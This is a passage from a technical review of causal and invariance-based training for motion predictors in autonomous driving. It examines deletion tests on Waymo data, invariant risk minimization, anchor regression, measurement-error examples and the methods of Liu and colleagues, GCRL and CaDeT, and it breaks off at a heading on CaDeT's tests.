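The first is that the labels leave out indirect influence, as the instructions about the queue of cars show. Suppose the first car in the queue has just braked, but the car directly ahead of Waymo's vehicle has not yet reacted. A good predictor should use this early warning, so its forecast should change if the first car is deleted, but the benchmark would count that change as a failure.

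The second is that the labellers judged road users one by one, while the main test deletes all the non-causal ones together. If two pedestrians are on the crosswalk, removing either one leaves the oncoming car waiting, but removing both lets it drive on. The instructions define a non-causal road user as one whose absence would not change what the driver does, so, read literally, they make both pedestrians non-causal. But the labellers had been told to include doubtful cases, so they would probably mark both as causal.

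Liu and colleagues support their argument with simulated pedestrians, because a simulation can rerun the same scene with someone missing. Removing two or more neighbours who were each non-causal on their own often changed a person's path. They also trained six predictors on simulated scenes and, when one neighbour was removed, compared how much each forecast changed with how much the person's path actually changed.

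On average, the two distances differed by 2.4 to 4.9 cm for non-causal neighbours, 33 to 72 cm for directly causal ones, and 35 to 72 cm for indirectly causal ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that predictors are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their main weakness is underestimating the relevant ones, especially those with an indirect influence.

The small difference for non-causal neighbours is weak evidence of robustness. By definition, removing one of them moves the person's true path by less than 2 cm, so a predictor that ignored all neighbours would have done better than all six on this measure. Removing a single person shifts the predictions by 2.4 to 4.9 cm, which is 8% to 18% of these predictors' average error. The simulated scenes averaged about 13 people, of whom 1.3 were non-causal, whereas most road users in Waymo's scenes are non-causal and the main test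 removes all the non-causal ones. Liu and colleagues describe the removal of single individuals as a simplified setting and leave group effects to later work.

Their criticisms are still a good reason not to attribute the whole 25% to 38% change to predictor error. But faulty labels cannot explain why predictors react differently to the same deletions, because if deleting road users labelled non-causal changed the true path, every accurate predictor should respond. The per-scene change was 37.5% for MultiPath++ and 12.7% for MTR, and MTR's lower figure was not the result of ignoring all road users. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained their predictors differently. The predicted turns in the middle of a straight road are also wrong, even if the labels were faulty.

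Liu and colleagues also propose training with more detailed labels. They use the simulation to rank neighbours by how much each one changes a person's path, and train the predictor so that its internal features change more when a more influential neighbour is removed. On real pedestrians from ETH/UCY, this reduced the average error from 0.517 to 0.494 m. Ordinary training with simulated scenes mixed in gave 0.507 m, and also removing non-causal neighbours from those scenes did not help (0.508 m).

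### Deletion as a sensor fault

The predictor receives the same input whether a road user was deleted or never detected. Deleting non-causal road users therefore imitates a detector that misses, for example, a row of parked cars. If the detector misses only a few, the mean error hardly changes; it rose by 1% or less for all six models in the test with equal numbers. Individual forecasts still shift, however, so a parked car that is detected in one frame and missed in the next could make the forecast jump back and forth.

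Deleting causal road users imitates a more dangerous fault, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. Roelofs and colleagues use this test mainly to check that the predictors react at all, because the vehicle might have driven differently if the pedestrian had not been there. In a missed detection, however, the pedestrian was there and the driver saw them, so the recorded path is still the correct one to predict. Deleting all causal road users raised the mean minADE by 8% to 13% across the six models, and this can be read as the added error from failing to detect them.

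Ignoring irrelevant (non-causal) road users does not protect a predictor when causal ones are missing. The predictions of MTR and EDA changed less than those of MultiPath++ when non-causal road users were deleted, but more when causal ones were deleted.

Deletion also leaves the remaining measurements unchanged, so it does not test noise, interrupted histories or identity switches. In the tests by Roelofs and colleagues, the predicted road user is Waymo's own vehicle, whose position does not come from a detector. If the model were predicting an oncoming car instead, its input would have errors in that car's history as well as any missing neighbours.

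These studies also do not show whether a predictor that is stable under deletion is robust to noise. Jost and colleagues ran both kinds of test, but on different predictors. They added noise to the inputs of Q-EANet and LAformer, and deleted labelled road users from the inputs of MTR and EDA.

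## When ignoring correlations should reduce error, and when it should not

Causal theory specifies which changes a predictor that relies only on causes should withstand. Most sensor faults are not among them, so the theory gives little reason to expect such a predictor to cope better with noisy or missing input.

### The invariance condition

The standard statement comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They consider data from several environments, which could be cities or types of road. Let $Y^e$ be the outcome in environment $e$, and $X^e_C$ the inputs that directly cause it. The condition is that in every environment

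$$Y^e=g(X^e_C,\varepsilon^e),\qquad \varepsilon^e\sim F_\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon^e\ \text{independent of}\ X^e_C .$$

The function $g$ turns the causes and random influences $\varepsilon$ into the outcome. Both $g$ and the distribution $F_\varepsilon$ must stay the same, but the inputs may change in any way. The probability of each outcome, given the causes, is then the same everywhere. If $\varepsilon$ is added to the rest, a predictor that has learned this relation also has the same mean squared error everywhere.

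In the crosswalk example, the outcome could be whether the oncoming car stops, and the causes could be a pedestrian in its path and the car's speed and distance. The condition can still hold if pedestrians are ten times as common in another city.

For linear models, Peters and colleagues prove that the complete set of direct causes satisfies the invariance condition, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. An incomplete set or a set of indirect causes may not satisfy it. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every set of inputs for invariance and keeps only the inputs common to every set that passes. If the environments are too similar, many sets pass and the method may identify no causes at all. The number of sets doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs give more than a million sets to test.

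Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to neural networks, which have to work out useful features from raw data. Their method, IRM, looks for features from which the best final prediction rule is the same in every training environment. In its practical form, it trains a predictor $\Phi$ to minimise

$$\sum_{e}\Bigl(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr),$$

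where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The second term multiplies the forecasts by a factor $w$ and measures how quickly the error changes as $w$ moves away from 1. If larger forecasts would be better in Boston and smaller ones in Singapore, the two cities disagree about the best rule and the penalty is high. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this disagreement counts compared with ordinary error.

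Ignoring unstable correlations can greatly reduce accuracy. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the outcome equals a cause $X_1$ plus noise with a variance of 10, and a second input, $X_2$, equals the outcome plus noise with a variance of 1. Using $X_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 10. Using both inputs reduces it to 0.91, because $X_2$ is closer to the outcome than $X_1$ is. But if something else sets $X_2$ to a million, the error of the predictor that uses both inputs becomes enormous, while the error of the one that uses only $X_1$ stays at 10.

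*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same trade-off in general terms. In a linear model, the causal weights minimise the worst error that arbitrarily strong changes to the inputs can produce, but they usually have higher error than an ordinary fit on data like the training data.

### When the sensor misreads the cause

The invariance condition applies to the true values of the causes, but a predictor's inputs are readings of those values. *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution* (2018) uses the standard measurement-error model, in which each reading is the true value plus an independent error.

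This example is made up for illustration. Let $X$ be the difference between the oncoming car's speed and the average speed, in metres per second, with a variance of 1. The outcome to predict is the distance the car gains or loses on an average car in one second. If the car keeps its speed, this distance is also $X$, in metres. The sensor reads $W=X+U$, where the noise $U$ has a variance of 1. A car in the next lane is in the same stream of traffic, and its speed relative to the average is $S=X+V$, where $V$ is independent noise, also with a variance of 1.

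| Predictor | Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to clean data | $W$ | 1 |
| Refitted to the noisy reading | $W/2$ | 0.5 |
| Refitted to the reading and the neighbour | $(W+S)/3$ | 0.33 |
| Same predictor, once $S$ is unrelated to $X$ | $(W+S)/3$ | 0.78 |

On clean data, the reading equals the outcome and the neighbour adds no information, so ordinary training already gives the neighbour no weight and uses only the cause. With the noisy sensor, this predictor is off by $U$, so its error is 1, which is no better than always forecasting the average speed.

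The refitted predictor halves the reading because half of the reading's variance is noise. The prediction error is then $X/2-U/2$, which has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Adding the neighbour's speed gives a second, independent indication of the car's speed, and the error becomes $(X-U-V)/3$, with a variance of 3/9, or about 0.33. This improvement comes from a correlation, since the neighbour's speed does not cause the outcome.

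In the last row, the correlation breaks because the neighbouring car is looking for a parking space. Its speed is now unrelated to $X$ but still has a variance of 2. The error is then $(2X-U-S)/3$, with a variance of (4 + 1 + 2)/9 = 0.78, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that ignores the neighbour. Using the neighbour's speed still gives a lower average error as long as the correlation breaks in fewer than 37.5% of scenes and holds in the rest.

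The relation between the reading $W$ and the outcome is not invariant either. When $W$ is the only predictor, its best weight is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sensor noise. The weight is 1 for a perfect sensor, 0.5 in the example and 0.2 when $\sigma^2$ rises to 4.

Training for invariance can select the wrong input in this example. Suppose half the training scenes come from the perfect sensor and half from the noisy one, and each sensor is treated as a separate environment. The best weight for $W$ differs between the two, so $W$ fails the invariance test. The best weight for $S$ is 0.5 in both, so the only useful linear predictor that passes relies entirely on the neighbour's speed and has an error of 0.5. Ordinary training on the pooled scenes gives the forecast $W/2+S/4$, whose error is 0.125 with the perfect sensor and 0.375 with the noisy one. If the neighbour's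 speed became unrelated to the car's, the invariant predictor's error would rise to 1.5, while the pooled forecast's would be 0.375 with the perfect sensor and 0.625 with the noisy one.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of noise. If the weights are $b_k$ and the readings have independent errors $\xi_k$, then

$$\text{noisy error}=\text{clean error}+\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]\,b_k^2 .$$

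Large weights amplify noise, and the best protection is a ridge penalty, which shrinks all the weights towards zero, whether their inputs are causes or only correlates. Under this penalty, spreading the weight over several inputs that carry the same information is better than relying on one, whereas a causal method may remove all but one. Training a linear model on noisy copies of the data has the same effect, because the noise adds this penalty to the training error.

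Some causal methods allow for measurement error. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) estimates causal weights from noisy inputs, but it assumes that the input errors have the same distribution in every environment. Sensor noise that grows with distance or rain would violate this assumption. Recovering the causal weight can also make predictions worse. *Causal Dantzig* notes that noise lowers the weight a regression finds, and that this lower weight gives the best linear prediction from the noisy input. In the example above, correcting for the noise would restore the weight to 1 and double the error.

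### Shifts of limited size

Changes between cities are rarely unlimited, so ignoring every unstable correlation may be too cautious. Anchor regression offers a compromise. It needs a variable $A$, the anchor, that differs between conditions and has no causes among the other variables. Traffic density could serve as an anchor if the cars in the scene hardly affect it. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, write the training objective as

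$$\mathbb{E}[r^2]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the outcome minus the forecast. The second term is the part of the error that the anchor could have predicted. It is large if, for example, the forecasts are too fast in dense traffic and too slow in light traffic.

For linear models, this objective equals the worst mean squared error over all changes to the anchor up to a certain size. If $A$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in training, these changes can raise its mean square to at most $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=3$, the guarantee covers deviations from the average density up to twice as large as in training. With $\lambda=0$, the method is ordinary least squares, which is protected against shifts no larger than those in its training data.

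Oberst and colleagues show that when the anchor is only available through a noisy proxy, the limit drops to $1+\lambda\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. If half of the variance in a traffic count is noise, the mean square covered by $\lambda=3$ falls from 4 to 2.5, which corresponds to deviations about 1.6 times as large as in training. Choosing $\lambda=6$ would restore the intended limit, but $\rho$ generally cannot be estimated from a single proxy. Two proxies with independent errors, such as a roadside counter and a count from the vehicle's own detector, are enough to restore the full guarantee.

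This result is sometimes relevant to driving data, where labels such as traffic density or weather are imprecise. But it concerns noise in labels that describe the training conditions, and the predictor does not need these labels on the road. The result does not protect against new noise in the car's observed past motion.

### When the measurement is missing

In the speed example, when a reading is missing, a predictor that uses only the cause has to guess the average, so its error is 1. A predictor that can switch to the neighbour has an error of 0.5. Discarding correlated inputs removes this backup. Similarly, a predictor that ignores a stopped car in the next lane can miss the only sign of a hidden pedestrian.

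*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) analyses predictors used on data with a different rate of missing values than the training data, where zeros replace the missing values. If every missing value is flagged, and values go missing either at random or depending only on inputs that are never missing, the best predictor is the same at every rate. Error still rises as more data go missing, because the flags don't recover the lost information, but there is no need to learn a new predictor. This requires a model flexible enough to use the flags, but not a causal method.

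The assumption about gaps may not hold in traffic. A detector misses distant cars more often, and a car's distance is part of the measurement that goes missing. It may also miss a pedestrian because of an unusual posture that would have helped predict their next movement.

Without flags, a predictor with correct causal weights can do far worse than one that always guesses the average. In one of the paper's examples, two causes of the outcome partly cancel. To illustrate with our own numbers, let $X_1$ have a variance of 1, let $X_2=-10X_1+\nu$, and let the outcome be $10X_1+X_2+\eta$, where $\nu$ and $\eta$ are independent noise terms with a variance of 1. The two terms in $X_1$ cancel, so always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 2. A predictor with the correct causal weights of 10 and 1 has an error of 1 on complete data, but the error rises to 101 if the software replaces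 $X_1$ with zero. Similarly, a predictor that detects a driver pressing hard on the accelerator but not the steep hill ahead would forecast too much acceleration.

In another of the paper's examples, two inputs carry the same information. The first is almost always missing in training, so the predictor learns to rely on the second. If the second is later the one usually missing, the forecast is no better than predicting the average, even though the first input would have been enough. A vehicle with two sensors could have this problem if one was unreliable during data collection and the other failed later. Randomly deleting either input during training would help, and the paper shows that for linear models this works much like a ridge penalty.

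### When the behaviour changes

Abnormal driving can violate the invariance condition directly. Peters and colleagues exclude interventions on the outcome, but a driver who runs a red light changes how the outcome depends on its causes. In the speed example, suppose an erratic driver's outcome is $-X$ instead of $X$. With a perfect sensor, the causal predictor's error rises from 0 to 4, four times the error of guessing the average. The neighbour doesn't help, because it only provides more information about $X$.

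Drunk drivers may behave similarly in every city, so treating drunkenness as another cause could restore invariance, but the autonomous vehicle cannot measure drunkenness. It can observe symptoms, such as a swerve two seconds ago, which may help prediction even if the swerve has little direct effect on where the driver's car goes next. A method that removed the swerve as non-causal would discard evidence of drunkenness.

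Some reactions are rare but normal. A driver who brakes at 9 m/s² for a child follows the rule that people brake for obstacles, so the relation between obstacles and braking may well be invariant. However, Arjovsky and colleagues define invariance only for feature values that occur in all the environments they compare. If the training data contain no such emergency, the predictor must extrapolate, and the invariance condition does not determine whether it does so correctly.

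### How invariance training can fail

Even when a suitable causal relation exists, training may not find it. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises IRM's main guarantee as covering linear models and requiring sufficiently diverse training environments. If a correlation is equally strong in all of those environments, its stability does not distinguish it from a cause. For example, if drivers keep to the right in every training city, data from another city where they keep to the right cannot show whether the predictor has learned a traffic rule or a law of motion.

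Some methods enforce another kind of invariance by requiring the features to have the same distribution in every environment. Even a true cause may not meet this requirement. Speeds, for example, differ between a motorway and a residential street, and a method that removed this difference would lose information the predictor needs. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) tests a weaker requirement, that the features have the same distribution in every domain among examples with the same outcome. It constructs a case in which a classifier meets this requirement and is 100% accurate in both training domains, but fails in a third because the distribution of the true cause has changed.

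*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The available training domains are usually not enough to identify which features are invariant, and even the right invariant features may predict poorly in the domain where the model is used.

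### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) made ordinary training, which pools the data from all domains, the main baseline for methods meant to work in new domains. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or outperformed the prominent alternatives on several benchmarks. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists average accuracies of 85.5% for ordinary training, 83.5% for IRM and 86.2% for CORAL, which aligns feature distributions.

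A more direct test is to select the causes by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* for 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes, income or voting. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking among the causes, and high blood pressure among the effects. In all 16 tasks, predictors that used all the inputs were more accurate than those that used only causes, both in the training domains and in new ones. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and similar methods, which they could test on eight of the tasks, typically did no better than standard models limited to causal inputs.

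Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that this does not refute the theory. In the three datasets with the largest gaps, many of the supposed causes had the least stable relation to the outcome, which suggests that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified them or that there were hidden confounders. Many of the other inputs were stable. In a simulation where the non-causal relations reversed between training and test, the causal predictor predicted better. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings challenge how realistic the theory's assumptions are, not the theory itself. Machlanski and colleagues also warn that a cause recorded with noise may be of little use for prediction, as in the speed example.

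*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ordinary training often performs best because the spurious correlations in popular test sets do not change in ways that hurt it. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), averages can also hide failures caused by spurious correlations.

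Stronger shifts do not guarantee a large benefit. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test data. Methods designed to generalize to new domains significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than an ordinary model trained without the added correlation.

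Recent comparisons have found similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternative training objectives on motion-sensor data and found that none significantly outperformed ordinary training. Several did significantly worse in one of the two test settings. The best alternative gained 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

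*Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (September 2026) is closer to the problem of sensor noise, because its domains are recording conditions. It tested models that recognise languages from clean audio, audio with wind and another noisy condition. Models trained on several conditions did better in an unfamiliar one than the average model trained on a single condition. Two methods that also forced the features to be similar across conditions did not improve on ordinary training. In this test, the benefit came from the variety of the training data, as it does when engineers train a motion predictor on noisy copies of its data.

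Causal knowledge may be more useful when engineers have some labelled data from the new domain. Kostin and colleagues study linear models trained on plentiful old data, each using a different set of inputs that might be invariant. A small sample from the new domain helps to choose among them. The required sample size is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in mean squared error between the best candidate and the others, so a difference ten times smaller requires about ten times as many examples. With too few examples, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so a few recorded drives might be enough to choose a predictor for a very different city, but not for one that differs only slightly.

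## Predictors trained to rely on invariant features

Most of these comparisons used images, tables or audio instead of traffic, but researchers have also built motion predictors meant to rely on invariant features. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes training them with invariant risk minimization (IRM) or with causal intervention, which averages the forecast over the possible values of a spurious influence.

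### Separating laws of motion from local style

In *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021) sort the factors associated with a pedestrian's path into three groups. Invariant variables represent physical laws, which hold everywhere. Style variables, such as how much distance people keep from each other, affect the path but differ between places. Spurious features, such as the level of sensor noise, tend to accompany certain paths without causing them.

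Training has three steps. The first trains an encoder $\phi$, which turns the history into features, and a decoder $g$, which turns the features into a path. It keeps the recordings from each location $e$ separate and minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Bigl[R^e(\phi,g)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_g R^e(\phi,g)\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

Here $R^e$ is the average forecast error at location $e$, and the gradient measures how much that error changes with small changes to the decoder. This is IRM's penalty applied to the whole decoder instead of a single factor. If a feature accompanies stopping at one location and walking on at another, no decoder that uses it can fit both locations. The penalty then pushes the encoder to drop the feature.

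It also pushes the encoder to drop style, because style differs between locations too. A second encoder $\psi$ therefore works out the style from a separate recording $o$ made at the same location. For a history $x$, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}=g\bigl(z+f(z,c)\bigr),\qquad z=\phi(x),\quad c=\psi(o),$$

where $f$ is a small network that adjusts the invariant features $z$ to the style $c$. The second step trains $\psi$ with a contrastive loss, which makes the style features of two scenes more alike if they come from the same location and less alike if they do not. The third step freezes $\phi$ and trains the other parts on forecast error and style loss together.

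Liu and colleagues tested the style encoder on simulated pedestrians who cross a circle. In the training scenes, the pedestrians stayed at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 m apart. The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

| Training | Distances seen in training | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.192 | 0.309 |
| With the invariance penalty | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
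| With the style encoder | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.242 |
| With both | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.221 |

The invariance penalty alone made no difference. Adding it to the style encoder lowered the error at 0.6 m by 0.005 m, which is within the variation between the five training runs. Nearly all of the gain came from the style encoder, which, unlike the ordinary predictor, receives an extra recording of how people behave at the test location. An ordinary network given the same recording might have improved as much.

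The separate style network made the predictor easier to adapt. Retraining only $f$ on 128 simulated examples with the new distance gave about the same accuracy as retraining the whole model on 320.

### A noise level that leaves the positions unchanged

The best-known result of this method is its robustness to "observation noise". Liu and colleagues added a variable to the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings, which have one position every 0.4 seconds. The predictor receives eight positions and forecasts the next twelve. The variable is

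$$\sigma_t=\alpha(\gamma_t+1),\qquad \gamma_t=\lVert v_{t+8}-v_t\rVert^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the movement from step $t$ to step $t+1$, so $\gamma_t$ is large if the pedestrian turns, stops or speeds up. The constant $\alpha$ differs between locations.

According to the appendix, the experimenters append $\sigma_t$ to the two coordinates as a third input and widen the network's first layer to accept it. The coordinates stay the same for every value of $\alpha$, even though the symbol $\sigma$ suggests the standard deviation of an error added to them.

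If a pedestrian walks 0.5 m per step and then stops, the change in movement gives $\gamma=0.25$. With $\alpha=1$, the third input is 1.25, compared with 1 for someone who keeps walking. With $\alpha=64$, the two values are 80 and 64. For either value of $\alpha$, the predictor receives the pedestrian's exact positions.

The third input also contains part of the future movement that the model is supposed to predict. As printed, the formula compares the movement at each step with the movement eight steps later. Even for the oldest of the eight observed positions, it needs the ninth and tenth positions, which are in the future. For the newest, it uses the pedestrian's movement 3.2 seconds ahead, which no real sensor could measure.

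A predictor trained in the ordinary way will therefore use $\sigma$. It trains at four locations, with $\alpha$ set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the experimenters then raise $\alpha$ to as much as 64 at a fifth location, "eth". At $\alpha = 64$, a pedestrian walking steadily has a third input of 64, eight times the largest value for a steady walker in training.

The test therefore measures whether the predictor has come to depend on a correlation that later changes. Readers misunderstand the result if they take it as evidence that the predictor is robust to noise in the positions. Liu and colleagues present the test as one of spurious correlations and give a realistic reason for it. Crowds hide people from the sensors and also make them swerve, so high noise levels can coincide with curved paths until an update to the perception software changes how it reports noise.

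*Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the published code and added its own method, GCRL. Every row in the table except GCRL uses STGAT, a recurrent network for pedestrians. "Counterfactual analysis" is an earlier causal method that estimates the influence of biased features and subtracts it. The values are average displacement errors in metres at "eth".

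| Method | $\alpha=8$ | $\alpha=16$ | $\alpha=32$ | $\alpha=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Counterfactual analysis | 0.80 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.68 |
| Invariance penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Invariance penalty, $\lambda=3$ | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Invariance penalty, $\lambda=5$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| GCRL | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
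| Ordinary training without $\sigma$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With an invariance penalty of $\lambda=3$, the error rose by 40% between $\alpha=8$ and $\alpha=64$, compared with 235% for ordinary training. The network was the same and the penalty adds no randomness, so enforcing invariance probably caused the smaller increase.

The last row gives STGAT's error on the unmodified recordings, which Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues list in their appendix. A predictor that never receives $\sigma$ has the same error in every column, because $\alpha$ cannot affect it. No causal method in the table has a lower error, and only counterfactual analysis matches it, at $\alpha=8$. The gain therefore means little in practice, since an engineer who suspected that $\sigma$ was unreliable could leave it out. Neither study compares its method with leaving out $\sigma$, or with ordinary training on copies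 of the data with many different values of $\alpha$.

A real vehicle would sometimes predict better by using its noise estimate, as the predictors of Da Silva Martins et al. did with the tracker's uncertainty. A predictor that learned to ignore such an input would lose that benefit.

Liu and colleagues also tested the penalty without the artificial variable. They trained STGAT on four of the ETH/UCY locations and tested it on the fifth, "hotel". The average error was 15% lower with the penalty than with ordinary training (0.457 m against 0.536 m). This test is more relevant to driving because the differences between the locations are real. But they report results for only this one test location, and a penalty on gradients can also reduce overfitting in general. Assigning the pedestrians at random to four made-up "locations" would help to show which effect explains the gain. If the penalty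 still lowered the error, the gain would not depend on finding features that are stable from place to place.

The experiments cover only pedestrians. Liu and colleagues expected similar benefits for vehicles but left the test to future work.

### Generating the history and the future from hidden causes

GCRL also distinguishes invariant features, here called $Z$, from local style $S$. Its causal graph has arrows from both to the history $X$ and to the future $Y$, and another from $X$ to $Y$. The location $E$ influences only $S$. Because $Z$ and $S$ affect both the history and the future, they are confounders. To remove their influence, Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues want to calculate

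$$p(Y\mid do(X),E=e)=\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p(S\mid E=e),\;Z\sim p(Z)}\bigl[p(Y\mid X,S,Z)\bigr].$$

This averages the forecast over all the styles found at the location, regardless of which style the observed history suggests.

The network first turns a history $x$ into two probability distributions, $q(s\mid x)$ for style and $q(z\mid x)$ for the invariant features. It draws random samples from both. From these samples, it forecasts the future and also reconstructs the history. Training maximises the average of

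$$\log q(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{q(y\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid x),\,q(z\mid x)}\!\left[p(y\mid x,s,z)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid s,z)\,p(s)\,p(z)}{q(s\mid x)\,q(z\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term rewards accurate forecasts. In the second, $p(x\mid s,z)$ rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other factors keep the two distributions close to reference distributions, $p(s)$ and $p(z)$, which the network also learns. The reference for style is a mixture of Gaussians, so that locations can form separate clusters. Engineers adapt the model to a new location by keeping the part that computes $z$ and retraining the rest.

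The causal formula draws $S$ and $Z$ independently of the history, but the network draws them from distributions that depend on it. The two agree only if $q(s\mid x)$ and $q(z\mid x)$ are the same for every history. According to the appendix, training eventually achieves this, but then $s$ and $z$ would contain no information about the pedestrian. In the ablation, forecasts from $z$ alone had an error of 0.105 m and forecasts from $s$ alone 0.219 m, so the samples seem to carry information.

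GCRL therefore appears to make an ordinary forecast that depends on the observed history. This is an advantage for a vehicle that only watches. A pedestrian who has kept a wide distance so far will probably continue to do so, and a forecast averaged over all styles would lose that information.

Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues attribute the constant error of 0.97 m to the network removing noise when it reconstructs "uncorrupted inputs", but the positions in this test were never corrupted. More likely, the network ignores $\sigma$, because its reconstruction target is the pedestrian's displacement from the starting point and keeping $\sigma$ would not improve that reconstruction.

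On the unmodified ETH/UCY data, GCRL is slightly less accurate than STGAT, the network it builds on. Its average error over the five locations is 0.54 m, compared with 0.50 m for STGAT. At the "eth" location, GCRL's error is 0.97 m and STGAT's is 0.80 m.

The study also casts doubt on whether $Z$ represents anything as definite as physical laws. The researchers trained GCRL five times and compared the features learned in each run, allowing for rescaling and rotation. The average correlation between runs was 0.956 for the style features but only 0.049 for the invariant ones. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues acknowledge that past positions alone do not identify $Z$. For example, a network cannot learn that people avoid obstacles if its input does not show the obstacles.

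In the simulated crowds with different minimum distances, GCRL's error was 8.8% lower on average than the error of Liu and colleagues' method. After both were retrained on a few scenes from a new distance, it was 34% lower. These comparisons favour GCRL because they count only the best of its 100 sampled paths, while the other method, as described, outputs a single path. The conference version of *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* also reports that without retraining, GCRL did worse than the baseline at distances of 0.7 m and above.

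The ablations cannot show whether the causal structure helps, because none of them removed the division into $S$ and $Z$ while keeping the random sampling and the reconstruction. Such a version would show whether the division adds anything to an ordinary generative model. In one simulated test, removing the layers that shape the reference distributions lowered the error from 0.087 to 0.077 m.

### Perturbing the features that should not matter

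CaDeT is a predictor for vehicles, and its evaluation is the broadest of the three. Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, represent a scene as a network of road users and lanes over time. To divide the information about a road user's surroundings, CaDeT calculates two sets of attention weights from the same scores:

$$\alpha_C=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \alpha_S=\text{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

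The vector $q$ describes the road user whose path the model predicts, the rows of $k$ describe its surroundings, and $d$ is the number of features. A neighbour that gets a high weight in $\alpha_C$ gets a low one in $\alpha_S$. CaDeT treats the features weighted by $\alpha_C$ as causal and those weighted by $\alpha_S$ as spurious. The causes are unlabelled, so the model has to learn this division during training.

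The algorithm in the supplement to *CaDeT* (2024) then perturbs the supposedly spurious features $Z$ in four steps:

1. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the features.
2. It measures how much $\mu$ and $\sigma$ vary between the examples in a training batch, which gives $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$.
3. It draws random numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from a standard bell curve and sets $\mu^*=\mu+\beta\,\Sigma_\mu$ and $\sigma^*=\sigma+\gamma\,\Sigma_\sigma$.
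4. It replaces the features with $\sigma^*\,(Z-\mu)/\sigma+\mu^*$.

For example, let $\mu=2$, $\sigma=1$, $\Sigma_\mu=0.5$ and $\Sigma_\sigma=0.2$. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both happen to be 1, the new mean is 2.5 and the new standard deviation is 1.2. A feature value of 3 then becomes 3.7. CaDeT repeats this 1,000 times to form an intervention set, $\mathcal{I}$.

The training objective is

$$L+\lambda\,\text{Var}_{I\in\mathcal{I}}\bigl(L_{\text{hol}}\mid do(P_S=I)\bigr).$$

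CaDeT's ordinary loss $L$ uses only the causal features, while the loss $L_{\text{hol}}$ also uses the spurious ones. The second term of the training objective penalises variation in $L_{\text{hol}}$ when the spurious features change. Once deployed, CaDeT forecasts from the causal features alone.

The algorithm implements $do(P_S=I)$ by adding scaled random numbers to features inside the network, although the notation suggests an intervention in traffic, such as removing a parked car. Training with this objective makes the network insensitive to whatever it has placed in the spurious part, but doesn't guarantee that a false link, for example between crosswalks and acceleration, ends up there rather than in the causal part.

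### The faults in CaDeT's tests

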